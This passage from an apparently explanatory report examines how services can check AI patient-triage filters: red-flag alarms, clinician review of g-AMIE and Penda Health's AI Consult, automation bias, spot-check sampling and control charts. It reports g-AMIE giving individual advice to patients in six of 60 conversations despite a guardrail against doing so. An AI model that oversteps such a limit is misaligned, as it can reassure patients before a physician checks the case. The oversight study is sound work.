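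Generic advice can fail even if the patient follows it exactly. Advice to come back if the pain gets worse may keep the woman with the headache at home, because her pain was at its worst in the first few seconds. More useful advice would be to go to an emergency department now if the pain peaked within seconds, and to call an ambulance if she becomes drowsy, confused or weak on one side. The first instruction works as a late red-flag question. The filter should give the most important advice early, since some patients will leave before the end.

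The evidence on whether patients understand and follow safety-netting advice is mostly indirect. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues sometimes misinterpreted the models' answers, and many NHS 111 callers did not follow the service's advice. Neither finding comes from a test of safety-netting, so it is unknown how many missed patients this advice would bring back.

A service can find out more by asking a sample of patients, a day later, what would make them seek help and where they would go. Repeated contact was associated with missed cases among NHS 111's COVID-19 callers, so a service should treat a second or third contact about the same problem as a red flag and send the patient to a clinician instead of back through the filter that cleared them.

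### What to track

The alarm rate is the easiest figure to collect, and a service should record it separately for each flag because one badly worded question can produce half of all alarms. A sudden fall may mean that patients are healthier or that a software update has broken a rule.

Response time should run from the message that contained the flag to the first contact with a clinician, and the slowest cases matter most. If staff answer 95 alarms in five minutes each and the other five in ten hours each, the average is about 35 minutes, which is far from what any patient waited. Alarms that nobody answered, and patients who left before anyone reached them, need separate counts because they have no response time.

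The service needs to record why staff overrode each alert and what happened to the patient afterwards. A high override rate may mean that the red flag is a poor indicator of urgent illness or that staff have stopped reading the alerts, and only patient outcomes can show which.

The number of emergencies that raise no alarm is the most important figure and the hardest to obtain. Each known case should prompt a review of the transcript. The detector needs correcting if the patient mentioned the symptom, and the filter needs a better question if they didn't.

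## Clinician review before the decision takes effect

A clinician who reads a case before the patient gets an answer can catch an emergency that the model and the red-flag checks have both missed. Hospitals already work this way when senior doctors sign off junior doctors' decisions. But the review takes a lot of clinician time, and its value depends on how often the reviewer notices that the model is wrong.

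### Which cases the clinician reads

A service can have a clinician review every case, only the cases where the model's confidence is low, or only those the filter would send away. Suppose the service has 100 hours of clinician time for the 10,000 requests in the earlier example. The filter would send away 7,925 of them, and the model's confidence is low for one in ten of all requests.

| Cases the clinician reads | What the clinician sees | Time per case | What the clinician can change |
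|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | All 10,000 requests, with the model's proposal | 36 seconds | Any disposition |
| Cases the model is unsure of | 1,000 requests below a confidence threshold | 6 minutes | The disposition of those patients only |
| Proposed send-aways | 7,925 requests the model would clear | 45 seconds | A decision to send someone away, but not a false alarm |

Curai Health's *AI-powered primary care real clinicians* advertises a service in which a doctor or nurse practitioner reads the patient's full intake and prepares a care plan, usually without a live conversation and within 60 minutes. The clinician can ask for a video or chat visit if the case is complex. The 60 minutes include any time the case spends waiting, so they don't show how long the clinician spends reading.

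Reviewing only the patients the AI proposes to send away, as in DERM's second read, takes just a fifth less work than reviewing every patient, because most patients don't have an emergency. Its main advantage is that escalations take effect at once. If a clinician had to approve every decision first, the woman with the headache might wait an hour for someone to confirm that she should go to hospital immediately. A service that reviews every case can avoid this delay by acting on escalations immediately and reviewing them afterwards.

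### Review when the model is unsure

Reviewing only the uncertain cases gives the clinician the most time per case, but it catches the model's errors only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. *From Concept to Clinic* (Saenz, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this in telemedicine. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters where its confidence was above a preset threshold. Below the threshold, the two matched in 87.0% of encounters.

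Disagreement was about three and a half times as common below the confidence threshold, so the AI's confidence was informative. But if a fifth of all encounters fell below the threshold and clinicians reviewed only those, then for every 1,000 encounters overall they would see 26 disagreements, and another 30 would go through without review. The threshold did better with the worst errors, excluding 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the truth, but nearly one in five were still above it.

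The study also left out many of the patients for whom a filter is most dangerous. It included only encounters that concerned a single problem and ended in a fairly definite diagnosis, which excluded patients with several unrelated complaints or a history that could fit many diagnoses.

A dangerous diagnosis can still be possible when the model is confident in the most likely one, so choosing cases for review by confidence can select the wrong ones, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The table compares two invented patients with headaches under a rule that a clinician reviews any case where the model is less than 90% confident.

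| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Tension-type headache | 95% | 50% |
| Migraine | 3% | 49.8% |
| Dangerous cause | 2% | 0.2% |
| Does a clinician read the case? | No | Yes |
| Is the danger above the 0.5% escalation threshold? | Yes | No |

The rule sends the clinician a patient whose two likely diagnoses are both harmless, and clears the one who is ten times as likely to be in danger. Raising the threshold helps only if it is set very high. If the model gives a harmless diagnosis a probability of *c*, the dangerous causes together can have a probability of up to 1 − *c*, so guaranteeing that they stay below 0.5% requires more than 99.5% confidence in the harmless diagnosis. Few patients with a new headache would meet that standard, so the clinician would again have to review nearly every case.

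Confidence should also fall when evidence is missing. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a way to test this on hospital records. After the model works up a case, it estimates the probability that its diagnosis is correct. The researchers then repeat the whole work-up five times with the presenting history withheld, and five more times with the confirming test results changed to normal. A model that stays as confident is not basing its confidence on the evidence. To test a patient filter the same way, researchers could delete the patient's answer about how quickly the pain peaked.

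Another risk is that the patient's condition is not among the model's options. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes 18 cases in which the correct diagnosis is missing from the options, and counts how many of the model's forced answers meet a confidence threshold of 0.90. Every answer that meets it is wrong, and a service that used the threshold would send none of those cases to a clinician.

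A safer trigger would use the combined probability of all the dangerous causes. It would also send the case to a clinician whenever an important red-flag question is unanswered, regardless of the model's confidence.

### Google's test of asynchronous oversight

Live supervision of AMIE, as in the Boston clinic, requires one physician per conversation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an arrangement that takes less physician time. Their version, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), interviews the patient without giving a diagnosis or individual advice, then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reviews both later.

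A second AI agent checks each of g-AMIE's messages for medical advice before the patient sees it, and can have the message rewritten up to three times. The physician's screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the draft message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Ten outpatient physicians helped design this screen, and they wanted it to show the transcript as well as the note.

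Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, going through each one once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had about five years' experience or less, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE, which is not how they normally work. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers told them to act as though they were responsible for the outcome. A further 19 physicians rated the results.

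| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after the review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

g-AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians on most measures, though Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, accept that the unfamiliar rules probably understate what the clinicians can do. The first row is a concern for any service that relies on prior review. In six of the 60 conversations, g-AMIE gave the patient individual advice before a physician had seen the case. A patient who hears something reassuring at that point may not wait for the reviewed answer.

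The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Their edits improved the physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios, perhaps because those drafts had more to correct. The independent raters approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and their most common objection was that the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately.

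In a filter, edits to the urgency matter more than edits to the diagnosis, and the reviewers may have done better at them. Adding an escalation was a common edit. The paper illustrates the screen with a real note from the study that doesn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. If the reviewers added escalations in the right cases, they caught some under-triage, even though their changes to the diagnoses mostly didn't help.

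Reviewers could not easily correct for missing information. Each scenario had ten red-flag symptoms that examiners thought the interviewer should cover. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. If reviewers suspected that a missing symptom mattered, they could not ask the patient about it directly. They could only request a follow-up, which they did in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases.

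Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If the four patients who needed a follow-up each had a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third. That would still be useful to a busy practice, but the reviews took far longer than the 36 or 45 seconds per case in the first table. A service that allows so little time cannot assume that its reviews will be as good as the ones Google tested.

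### Wrong advice in Kenyan clinics

Google's study used actors, but Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model with real patients since 2024. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, commented on the clinician's notes and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in all three studies below. The studies show how clinicians respond to a language model's mistakes during real consultations. However, AI Consult did not filter patients, because the clinician had already met the patient and was free to ignore the advice.

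In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 such consultations from July to September 2024. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, or 58% of the 115. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result, but with only 67 cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 4.4%.

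Many of the harmful recommendations would have been hard to spot. The panel judged that only 14 of the 1,469 responses failed to align with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones mostly or fully followed them. About a third of the harmful responses left out a critical possible diagnosis. A filter that misses a haemorrhage makes the same kind of error, and to catch it a reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

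The clinicians followed helpful advice far less often. When their own notes contained a risk to the patient, the tool's advice led them to reduce it in only 22% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice, but inertia could explain part of the difference. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all consultations. When the researchers audited the major concerns, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing would count as having adopted harmful advice in those cases, and as having ignored the advice when it was helpful.

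Penda then rebuilt the tool to check the notes automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section and show a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but has to open and acknowledge a red one. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In that group, 3.8% of patients later reported that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, but the difference was not significant. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

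A randomised trial of the rebuilt tool followed in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. In the trial, 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, again with no significant difference after adjustment. The notes were better with the tool, but better notes don't always mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of a language model at two Nigerian clinics, by using on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate care.

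The trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. Its expert panel rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them, but judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716. At least 634 of the unjustified responses were therefore to advice the panel had rated favourably. Clinicians had to acknowledge the alert, but they fully followed it in only 19.5% of cases.

The Kenyan clinicians erred mostly by disregarding the tool and keeping their own plan. A clinician reviewing a patient filter's decision starts from the model's plan. If reviewers are as reluctant to change that plan as the Kenyan clinicians were to change theirs, they would approve whatever the filter proposes.

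### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it against other evidence. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. A reviewer who reads "tension-type headache, self-care" above a transcript may look for details that fit this diagnosis and miss the word "suddenly".

Measuring the bias requires knowing what the same clinicians would have decided without the advice. The clearest design randomly gives physicians correct advice, deliberately wrong advice or no advice on the same cases. If they recognise 80% of emergencies unaided but only 60% when the AI has called them routine, the wrong advice has lowered recognition by 20 percentage points. The Kenyan trial randomised access to the tool, not the accuracy of its advice, so it cannot separate this effect from the benefit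 of correct advice. An experiment that gives only correct advice can show whether clinicians trust a good system, but not whether they catch a wrong answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, includes one such experiment, an online study of strep throat.

The effect on a filter depends on *q*, the share of the filter's misses that the reviewer catches. If the filter has a sensitivity of 95%, the sensitivity of the filter and reviewer together is

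0.95 + 0.05*q*.

A reviewer who catches three in five of the filter's misses raises overall sensitivity to 98%, while one who catches one in five raises it to only 96%. A reviewer's ordinary skill at recognising emergencies is a poor guide to *q*, the share of misses they catch, because the filter tends to miss emergencies that look harmless in writing. Often the patient has left something out.

A reviewer's false alarms can outweigh the benefit of the emergencies they catch. Suppose a reviewer checks all 7,925 patients the AI proposes to send away, catches three of the five missed emergencies, and wrongly escalates 10% of the 7,920 patients who are well. That makes 792 extra false alarms, or 264 for each emergency caught. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, this review does more harm than good, even before counting the clinician's time. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it would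 be worth doing.

### Rare errors and long queues

Most clinicians would find it hard to stay alert to errors this rare. With one emergency in every 1,585 cleared patients, a reviewer who reads 100 cases a day would see one about every 16 working days, and would probably never hear about the ones they missed. Someone who approved every case without reading it would be right 99.94% of the time. The service could not identify this person by how often they agreed with the model, because a careful reviewer would also agree with a good filter nearly every time.

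Reviewers can become too cautious, as DERM's second readers seem to have done, even after long hours of agreeing with the AI. Reviewers with a long queue and a target to meet may instead approve too readily, so the same safeguard could fail in opposite ways at two hospitals.

The workload itself is large. At three minutes a case, reading the 7,925 proposed send-aways takes 396 hours, or 132 hours for each emergency caught if the reviewer finds three of the five. The time spent waiting for a review also grows quickly as the reviewer gets busier. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely, the average wait before a review starts is

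average review time × *b* / (1 − *b*),

where *b* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With three-minute reviews, patients wait an average of 12 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 57 minutes at 95%. At 99%, they wait about five hours. A service that plans for its reviewers never to be idle will therefore have long queues, and reviewers can shorten them only by reading faster.

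### Making the review count

One remedy is to have the reviewer read the transcript and record a disposition before seeing the model's answer. This prevents the model's answer from shaping the first reading, and a disagreement between the reviewer and the model shows that the case needs a closer look. With AI Consult, the clinician similarly writes something before the tool comments on it.

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the model's may be unwilling to revise it. Penda saw similar reluctance in early tests, when its tool gave feedback as the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and didn't want to take it back, so Penda moved the feedback earlier. To work around this reluctance, a service can act on the more urgent of the reviewer's and the model's dispositions unless a second clinician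 agrees to the milder one. Reviewing a case without the model's summary also takes longer. Services that don't have time to do this for every case could reserve it for complaints such as headache and chest pain, where a missed emergency can kill within hours.

Because real errors are rare, the service can add test cases to the queue. It takes invented or past emergencies, labels them as routine, and records whether the reviewer catches them. If one case in 100 is a test, a reviewer who reads 100 cases a day would see one test a day, but only one real miss every three weeks. This adds 1% to the workload and lets the service estimate *q*, which is hard to do any other way. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 test cases, the estimate is 80%, with a confidence interval from 67% to 89%.

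The estimate will be too high if reviewers learn to recognise the test cases, or if those cases are easier than real misses. A test case in which the patient mentions a thunderclap headache only shows whether the reviewer reads carefully. Some test cases should therefore omit the decisive fact, with a request for more information scored as the correct response. Neither the Google study nor the Kenyan studies used inserted test cases, and the effect of such cases on reviewers of a patient filter is unproven.

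Limiting the number of cases per reviewer protects the time available for each case, but the service has to decide what happens to cases over the limit. If the filter's decisions take effect without review once the limit is reached, patients lose the safeguard on the busiest days. The safer default is to offer an appointment to patients whose cases haven't been reviewed. This is expensive, which gives managers a reason to employ enough reviewers.

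Reviewers also need to see the transcript as well as the summary, because a summary can report a symptom or sign as absent when it was never mentioned. In the records that Agweyu and colleagues examined, the model invented or misread something in 3.4% of its responses. In one, it stated that the patient had no signs of dehydration when the clinician's note did not mention hydration. A reviewer with only the summary would have no reason to doubt such a statement. However, the transcript takes longer to read, and in 27% of the Boston clinic's surveys, doctors said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's notes.

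A short list beside the summary could provide much of the same benefit by showing each important red flag as present, absent or not asked, with a link to the patient's own words. g-AMIE didn't cover more than a third of the examiners' red flags, and the list would let a reviewer see those gaps at once. The list helps only if the reviewer can act on it, so the screen should also let them send the patient a question and hold the decision until the answer arrives. For the woman with the headache, the reviewer would ask how quickly the pain reached its peak. If she doesn't reply within minutes, someone should ring her.

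## Spot-checks and follow-up of patients sent away

A service that cannot have a clinician review every decision can let the filter's decisions take effect and have a clinician check a sample of them afterwards. This spot-check protects only the few patients in the sample. It is mainly used to estimate how many ill patients the filter sends away, which the service cannot learn from the patients the filter escalates.

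### Verification bias

Suppose the network in the example of 10,000 requests examines only the patients its filter escalates. It finds the 95 emergencies among them but not the five it sent away, so the filter appears to have caught 95 out of 95. If one of the five comes back, the apparent sensitivity is 95 out of 96, or 99%. A filter that caught only 50 of the 100 emergencies could also appear to have caught them all. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when a test's result influences who gets the examination that would show whether the result was right.

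Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. It is normal in the other 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of the people with an abnormal scan had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of the others. Scaling each group up to its full size gives a sensitivity of

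(50 / 0.75) / (50 / 0.75 + 5 / 0.10) = 66.7 / 116.7 = 57%.

The correction assumes that the people who had a biopsy were typical of everyone with the same scan result. Diverted patients who come back to a service are not typical, because many return when they feel worse. Scaling up from them would exaggerate the number of misses, and counting only them would understate it. If the service examines everyone in a random sample of diverted patients, the assumption holds by design. Cronin and Vickers suggest this for studies in which researchers anticipate the problem.

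The sample must also be large enough to contain several misses. In the scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a real study of 435 women, which had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a self-collected swab test. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

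### What a transcript cannot show

A reviewer who reads only the transcript has no more information than the model had. If the woman with the headache never mentioned how quickly the pain peaked, the reviewer may agree that she could stay at home, and the spot-check would record the decision as correct.

An audit of cervical screening in Poland gives an idea of how often the record lacks evidence of disease. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, linked about three million smears from 2010 to 2013 to the national cancer registry. They found 613 negative smears from women who were diagnosed with cervical cancer within the next 42 months, or 2.1 per 10,000 negative results. Three senior pathologists re-read 374 of these slides, mixed with 866 randomly chosen ones, without knowing which were which. At least two of the three judged 55% of the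 374 to be abnormal and 24% to be normal. Re-reading would probably not have caught the cancers in that 24%, because the slides seemed to contain no abnormal cells.

The pathologists also judged 24% of the randomly chosen ordinary negative smears to be abnormal, so not every "abnormal" verdict on the 374 proves that the first reader made a mistake. They often disagreed with each other, with an overall kappa of 0.27 on the missed cases and 0.14 on the others. A service that reviews known misses should mix them with ordinary cases in the same way, because a reviewer who knows that the patient had a haemorrhage will find warning signs more easily.

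For a spot-check, the reviewer should phone the patient, ask the red-flag questions that the filter left out, and arrange an examination if the answers are inconclusive. A same-day call may also be early enough to help the patient. Some patients will not answer. Most of them may be at work, but a few could be in hospital or dead. The service should check hospital and death records for these patients instead of replacing them with patients who do answer.

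A phone call is still a weaker check than the tests that escalated patients get. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, gives the example of a simple test for a broken elbow. The plan was to X-ray patients who tested positive and phone the others after 7 to 10 days, recalling only those whose answers raised concern. But 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to estimate what X-raying everyone would have shown, the test's negative predictive value fell below the 97% its developers wanted. Some of the extra fractures may have been too minor to matter, but a service should still report misses found by phone separately from those found by examination, because the two methods do not measure the same thing.

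### Reviewers who miss the same cases

American laboratories that re-read negative smears mostly report a sensitivity well above 95%, but large blinded studies find it is around 80%, according to Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009) in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*. They attribute the gap mainly to the second readers, who in one trial caught only 30% of the abnormal smears they re-read and none of the more serious ones.

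A laboratory in Montreal reported on 51,792 smears that one person checked quickly and a different person then read in full. The laboratory counted the abnormal smears that the quick check missed and the full reading found, and used that count to correct its estimates of sensitivity. The corrected sensitivity was 85% in one period and 88% in the next, and individual readers ranged from 64% to 100%.

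A service that uses a patient filter can make a similar correction with the test cases described earlier, in which a known emergency is labelled "routine". It divides the rate of misses its reviewers find by the share of test cases they catch. If they find two misses in 1,000 reviews but catch only 40% of the test cases, the estimated rate is five in 1,000. At least two laboratories in Wales have run this kind of test by putting known abnormal slides among those for rapid review, according to *Technological advances*.

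Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) had people pose as patients and phone 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres for their study *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*. The researchers had written the cases, so they knew which questions the staff should have asked and which level of care was right. Invented requests could test whether a patient filter asks the right questions in the same way, but they can't show how often real patients leave out a decisive fact.

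### Three thousand reviews without a miss

The calculation used for AMIE's hundred conversations also applies to spot-checks. After *n* random reviews without a miss, the upper 95% limit on *r*, the share of diverted patients whom the filter should have escalated, has a simple approximation:

*r* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If no adverse event occurs in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. If a service reviews 1,000 patients who were sent away and finds no misses, the upper limit for its miss rate is about 3 in 1,000. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 reviews without a miss, which take 500 hours at ten minutes each.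 If its reviewers recognise only half of the misses, it needs about 6,000 reviews.

A good filter can easily fail this test. The filter in the example of 10,000 requests wrongly diverts one patient in 1,585, which is below the limit, but 3,000 reviews would find no misses only 15% of the time. A service should therefore decide in advance how it will continue after a miss. About 4,700 reviews with one miss, or about 6,300 with two, are enough to support the same claim.

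### Fifty thousand diverted patients

Suppose a large service sends away 50,000 patients in a month, and 100 of them needed urgent care. A clinician reviews 1,000 at random and recognises every miss. The clinician will find two misses on average, but about 13% of such samples will contain none. Each miss found represents 50 patients, so finding one, two or four gives an estimate of 50, 100 or 200 patients wrongly sent away. The standard error of this estimate, a measure of its typical distance from the true number, is about 71. If the filter also correctly escalated 900 emergencies, its estimated sensitivity would be 95%, 90% or 82%.

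The clinician can find more misses by focusing on patients more likely to be ill, such as those who skipped a red-flag question or have contacted the service before. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, a Danish study, suggests adding patients who describe their symptoms in unusual ways. If 70 of the 100 misses are among the 5,000 highest-risk cases, reviewing 500 of those cases yields seven misses on average, while reviewing 500 of the other 45,000 yields only a third of one.

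The estimate then has to allow for the different sampling rates. If group *h* contains N_h patients, of whom the clinician reviews n_h and finds x_h misses, then

estimated total = Σ N_h × x_h / n_h.

In this example, a miss in the high-risk group counts as ten patients and a miss in the other group counts as 90. Seven misses in the high-risk group and none in the other give an estimate of 70 missed patients, and a single miss in the other group would raise the estimate to 160. Without the weights, seven misses in 1,000 reviews would give an estimate of 350.

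The standard error is the square root of Σ N_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h, where p_h is the share of patients in group *h* whom the filter wrongly diverted. The table compares four ways to use the 1,000 reviews.

| Reviews of high-risk and other cases | Misses found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random (about 100 and 900) | 2.0 | 71 |
| 500 and 500 | 7.3 | 58 |
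| 336 and 664 | 5.1 | 55 |
| 1,000 and none | 14.0 | No estimate possible |

Splitting the reviews equally between high-risk and lower-risk patients finds more than three times as many misses as a random sample, but lowers the standard error by less than a fifth. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 45,000 lower-risk patients, among whom misses are rare and each one found counts as 90 in the estimate. Even the best possible split for estimating the total, shown in the third row, barely improves the estimate. Reviewing only high-risk cases finds the most misses but gives no information about the 30 in the lower-risk group. A service should review mostly high-risk cases if it wants to learn from its errors, but it needs a much larger sample to estimate its error rate. Reducing the standard error to 20 with a random sample would take about 10,000 reviews, a fifth of everyone the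 filter sent away.

Existing audits differ in which cases they recheck and how thoroughly. US regulations require laboratories to re-read at least 10% of the cervical smears their screeners judge negative. The sample must include random cases and, where possible, smears from women at higher risk, and the laboratory must finish the review before reporting those results. According to *Technological advances*, experts in Britain preferred a 60-second recheck of every negative smear because it prevented as many missed cases as fully re-reading 10%. For Belgium's out-of-hours phone line, Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues (2021) audited an uncertain category, checking a random 180 of the 756 calls that operators had classed as "unwell for no clear reason" (*The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium*).

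### Linking patients to later records

Linking to hospital, cancer and death records can cover every patient sent away, without phone calls. It finds patients who came to harm or sought care elsewhere, but misses those who were in danger and recovered at home.

The earlier comparison of NHS 111 call advisers and nurses could not show whose decisions were more accurate. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, have since linked the same 98,946 calls to emergency department visits and hospital admissions in the next 24 hours. Of the patients who were then admitted, call advisers had rated 94.1% as needing care within six hours, and nurses had rated 81.5% that way. The nurses raised far fewer false alarms, but they gave 1,477 of the 7,931 admitted patients a less urgent rating.

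Not all of the 1,477 were mistakes. Hospitals discharged 63% of them within a day, and recorded 66 of those short stays as planned admissions. A patient's condition can also change after the call. A more specific measure is the urgency the emergency department assigned on arrival. The department placed 3,003 patients in its two most urgent categories, and the nurses had rated 493 of these (16%) as able to wait more than six hours.

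The advice patients receive also influences these outcomes. Of the callers whom nurses rated as needing care within two hours, 46% went to an emergency department, compared with 21% of those whom call advisers had rated that way. Nurses may have been better at recognising who needed to go, but the gap could also arise because they spoke to the patients last, and patients are more likely to go to hospital when someone has just told them to. Prompt treatment can distort the results in the other direction, since a patient who recovers because the filter escalated them in time may look like a false alarm.

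The length of the follow-up window also matters. In the COVID-19 data from Marincowitz and colleagues, about 27% of the deaths and cases of organ support occurred within three days of the first call and 56% within a week. A three-day window would have missed most of them, but a longer one includes more illness unrelated to the original request. If one person in 1,000 visits an emergency department each day for unrelated reasons, 50,000 diverted patients will make about 50 such visits in one day and 1,500 in 30 days. The 100 patients the filter missed could be hard to find among them.

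| Linked record | Window in the studies | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visit | 24–48 hours | The visit may follow the service's own advice, or may not have been necessary |
| Hospital admission | 24 hours | Some admissions are short or planned |
| Death or organ support | 30 days | The patient may have become ill after the request |
| Cancer diagnosis | 42 months | There may have been no sign of cancer at the time |

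*Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance* followed 12,653 adults who rang Yorkshire's ambulance service with suspected COVID-19. Of the 1,405 who died or needed organ support within 30 days, 70 had received no emergency response, a sensitivity of 95%. NHS 111's sensitivity for the same outcome was 74%. However, the ambulance service gave an emergency response to 84% of its callers, while NHS 111 arranged urgent care for about 40%, so the difference in sensitivity doesn't show that either service was better at recognising serious illness.

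To find out whether a filter has increased harm, a service needs to compare its patients with similar patients who did not go through it. Patients who use an online form may be younger and healthier than those who ring, and hospitals are fuller in winter whatever software a practice uses. The Patchs trial deals with this by randomising practices. Where that is impossible, Alamoudi and colleagues suggest tracking outcomes before and after the filter is introduced, alongside outcomes at matched practices that don't have it.

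Cancer takes the longest to follow up. In 2021, the Polish pathologists were still re-reading smears from 2010 to 2013, and laboratories supplied only 431 of the 613 slides the pathologists needed. Some laboratories had destroyed their negative slides, which the law allowed. A service that wants to investigate a late diagnosis must keep the transcript, the disposition and the version of the software that produced it for several years.

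### Control charts and stopping rules

A control chart plots a count over time with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Suppose the service with 50,000 diverted patients a month reviews 1,000 of them at random and finds two misses a month on average. Such counts have a standard deviation of about √2, so the usual upper limit, three standard deviations above the average, is

2 + 3√2 = 6.2.

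Seven or more misses in a month would therefore set off an alarm. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 18 years. But if a software update doubles the number of wrongly diverted patients from 100 to 200 a month, the chart takes nine months on average to detect it. By then the filter has wrongly sent away about 900 more people than it would have without the update.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects such a change sooner because it adds up small excesses. Each month, the service adds the number of misses above three to a running total, or subtracts the shortfall, but keeps the total at zero or above. It raises the alarm when the total reaches five. Starting from zero, three months with four, five and five misses bring the total to one, three and then five, which raises the alarm, although none of those months would set off the first chart. With these settings, the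 service detects a doubling after about five months on average and has a false alarm about once in 16 years.

Reviews of high-risk cases are even more useful for detecting a rise in misses. If the clinician finds seven misses a month among 500 high-risk cases, the upper limit on an ordinary control chart is just under 15. If misses in that group then doubled, the chart would signal after a little over two months on average. These reviews would not detect a change that affected only the other 45,000 patients, so the service also needs some random reviews.

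The service should write down before launch what it will do when an alarm sounds. Otherwise managers can explain away each miss as an unusual case, especially once the practice depends on the time the filter saves. For example, the service might return all headache and chest pain requests to clinician review when the CUSUM reaches five. It might also pause the filter for a complaint after a single miss if the transcript contained an obvious red flag, such as a thunderclap headache. The service should also name in the plan the person who can switch the filter off.

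These rules have to allow for repeated checks. A service that applies a test with a 5% false alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^12). It may then start to ignore the alarms. Control charts use much stricter limits for this reason.

A shortfall in spot-checks should also trigger a planned response. If clinicians complete only 200 of the planned 1,000 reviews, the number of misses they find can fall even if the filter has become more dangerous. A reasonable response is to have clinicians review more decisions before they take effect until the spot-checks are back to the planned number. The count of reviews also restarts after a major change to the model, because 3,000 reviews without a miss are evidence only about the version that made those decisions.

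### Samples for smaller groups

An average safety rate can hide a serious problem in a small group of patients. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a systematic review of out-of-hours telephone triage, which found triage safe for 97% of all patients and 89% of those with urgent problems, but for only 46% in studies of high-risk groups.

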